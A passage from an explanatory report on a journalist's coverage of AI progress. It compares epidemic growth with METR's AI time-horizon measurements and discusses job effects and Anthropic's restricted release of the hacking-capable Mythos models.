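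Infections can grow much faster than AI's time horizon. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month. A time horizon that doubles every seven months takes almost six years to grow that much, and one that doubles every 3.6 months takes three. A two-week delay in responding to the epidemic would allow infections to grow 25-fold, while AI's time horizon would grow by about 5% in that time at the seven-month rate. Governments have more time to prepare for AI, although they tend to take longer to pass legislation than to issue an emergency order.

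Epidemics and AI also grow for different reasons. Each infected person infects others, so an epidemic grows by itself until people change their behaviour or too few remain to infect. AI improves because companies pay for research, chips and electricity, although AI now helps with the research. Becker told Manthorpe in February 2026 that AI couldn't yet improve itself, but that AI tools were probably helping researchers progress faster. By November, METR had estimated in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

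The epidemic analogy is weakest in linking the numbers to their effects. More infections lead fairly predictably to more hospital patients and deaths, but there is no similar rule for converting a longer time horizon into lost jobs, and some of the effects will be beneficial, as Warner himself said. Manthorpe found little sign of AI in British or American employment statistics in February 2026, and job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were rising. Becker replied that such statistics lag by some months, while much of the progress was very recent.

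Warner's call for a plan doesn't depend on the analogy. If a government needs two years to prepare, time horizons could grow 11-fold in that time at the slower rate or 100-fold at the faster one, so it has to plan for systems that don't exist yet. The article doesn't specify what the plan should contain. Warner praised the government's sovereign AI fund and the UK's AI Security Institute, which investigates technical risks, but a plan for unemployment would need different measures.

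### Mythos and the risk of misuse

Both of Manthorpe's articles are mainly about economic disruption. He mentions loss of control only briefly, when he describes self-improving AI as a "science fiction fear" in the February article and reports Becker's view that it hadn't arrived. His podcast appearance of 22 April 2026 was about misuse.

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because tests showed it was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the show notes from Sky News, the company gave access to a few large technology companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could protect their software. Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws, so the model can help either. Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool, provided no one steals the model and no rival releases an equivalent first.

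Manthorpe and Paterson, again the host, discussed the potential dangers and how safe the UK was. The episode's title, *Why the dangers of Mythos AI may be a myth*, is partly a pun on the model's name and not necessarily Manthorpe's verdict, as the episode notes leave open whether the dangers are real.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, the problem Manthorpe had written about in February. Anthropic has since stopped withholding its most capable models and instead controls who can use them and for what. In November 2026 it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use.
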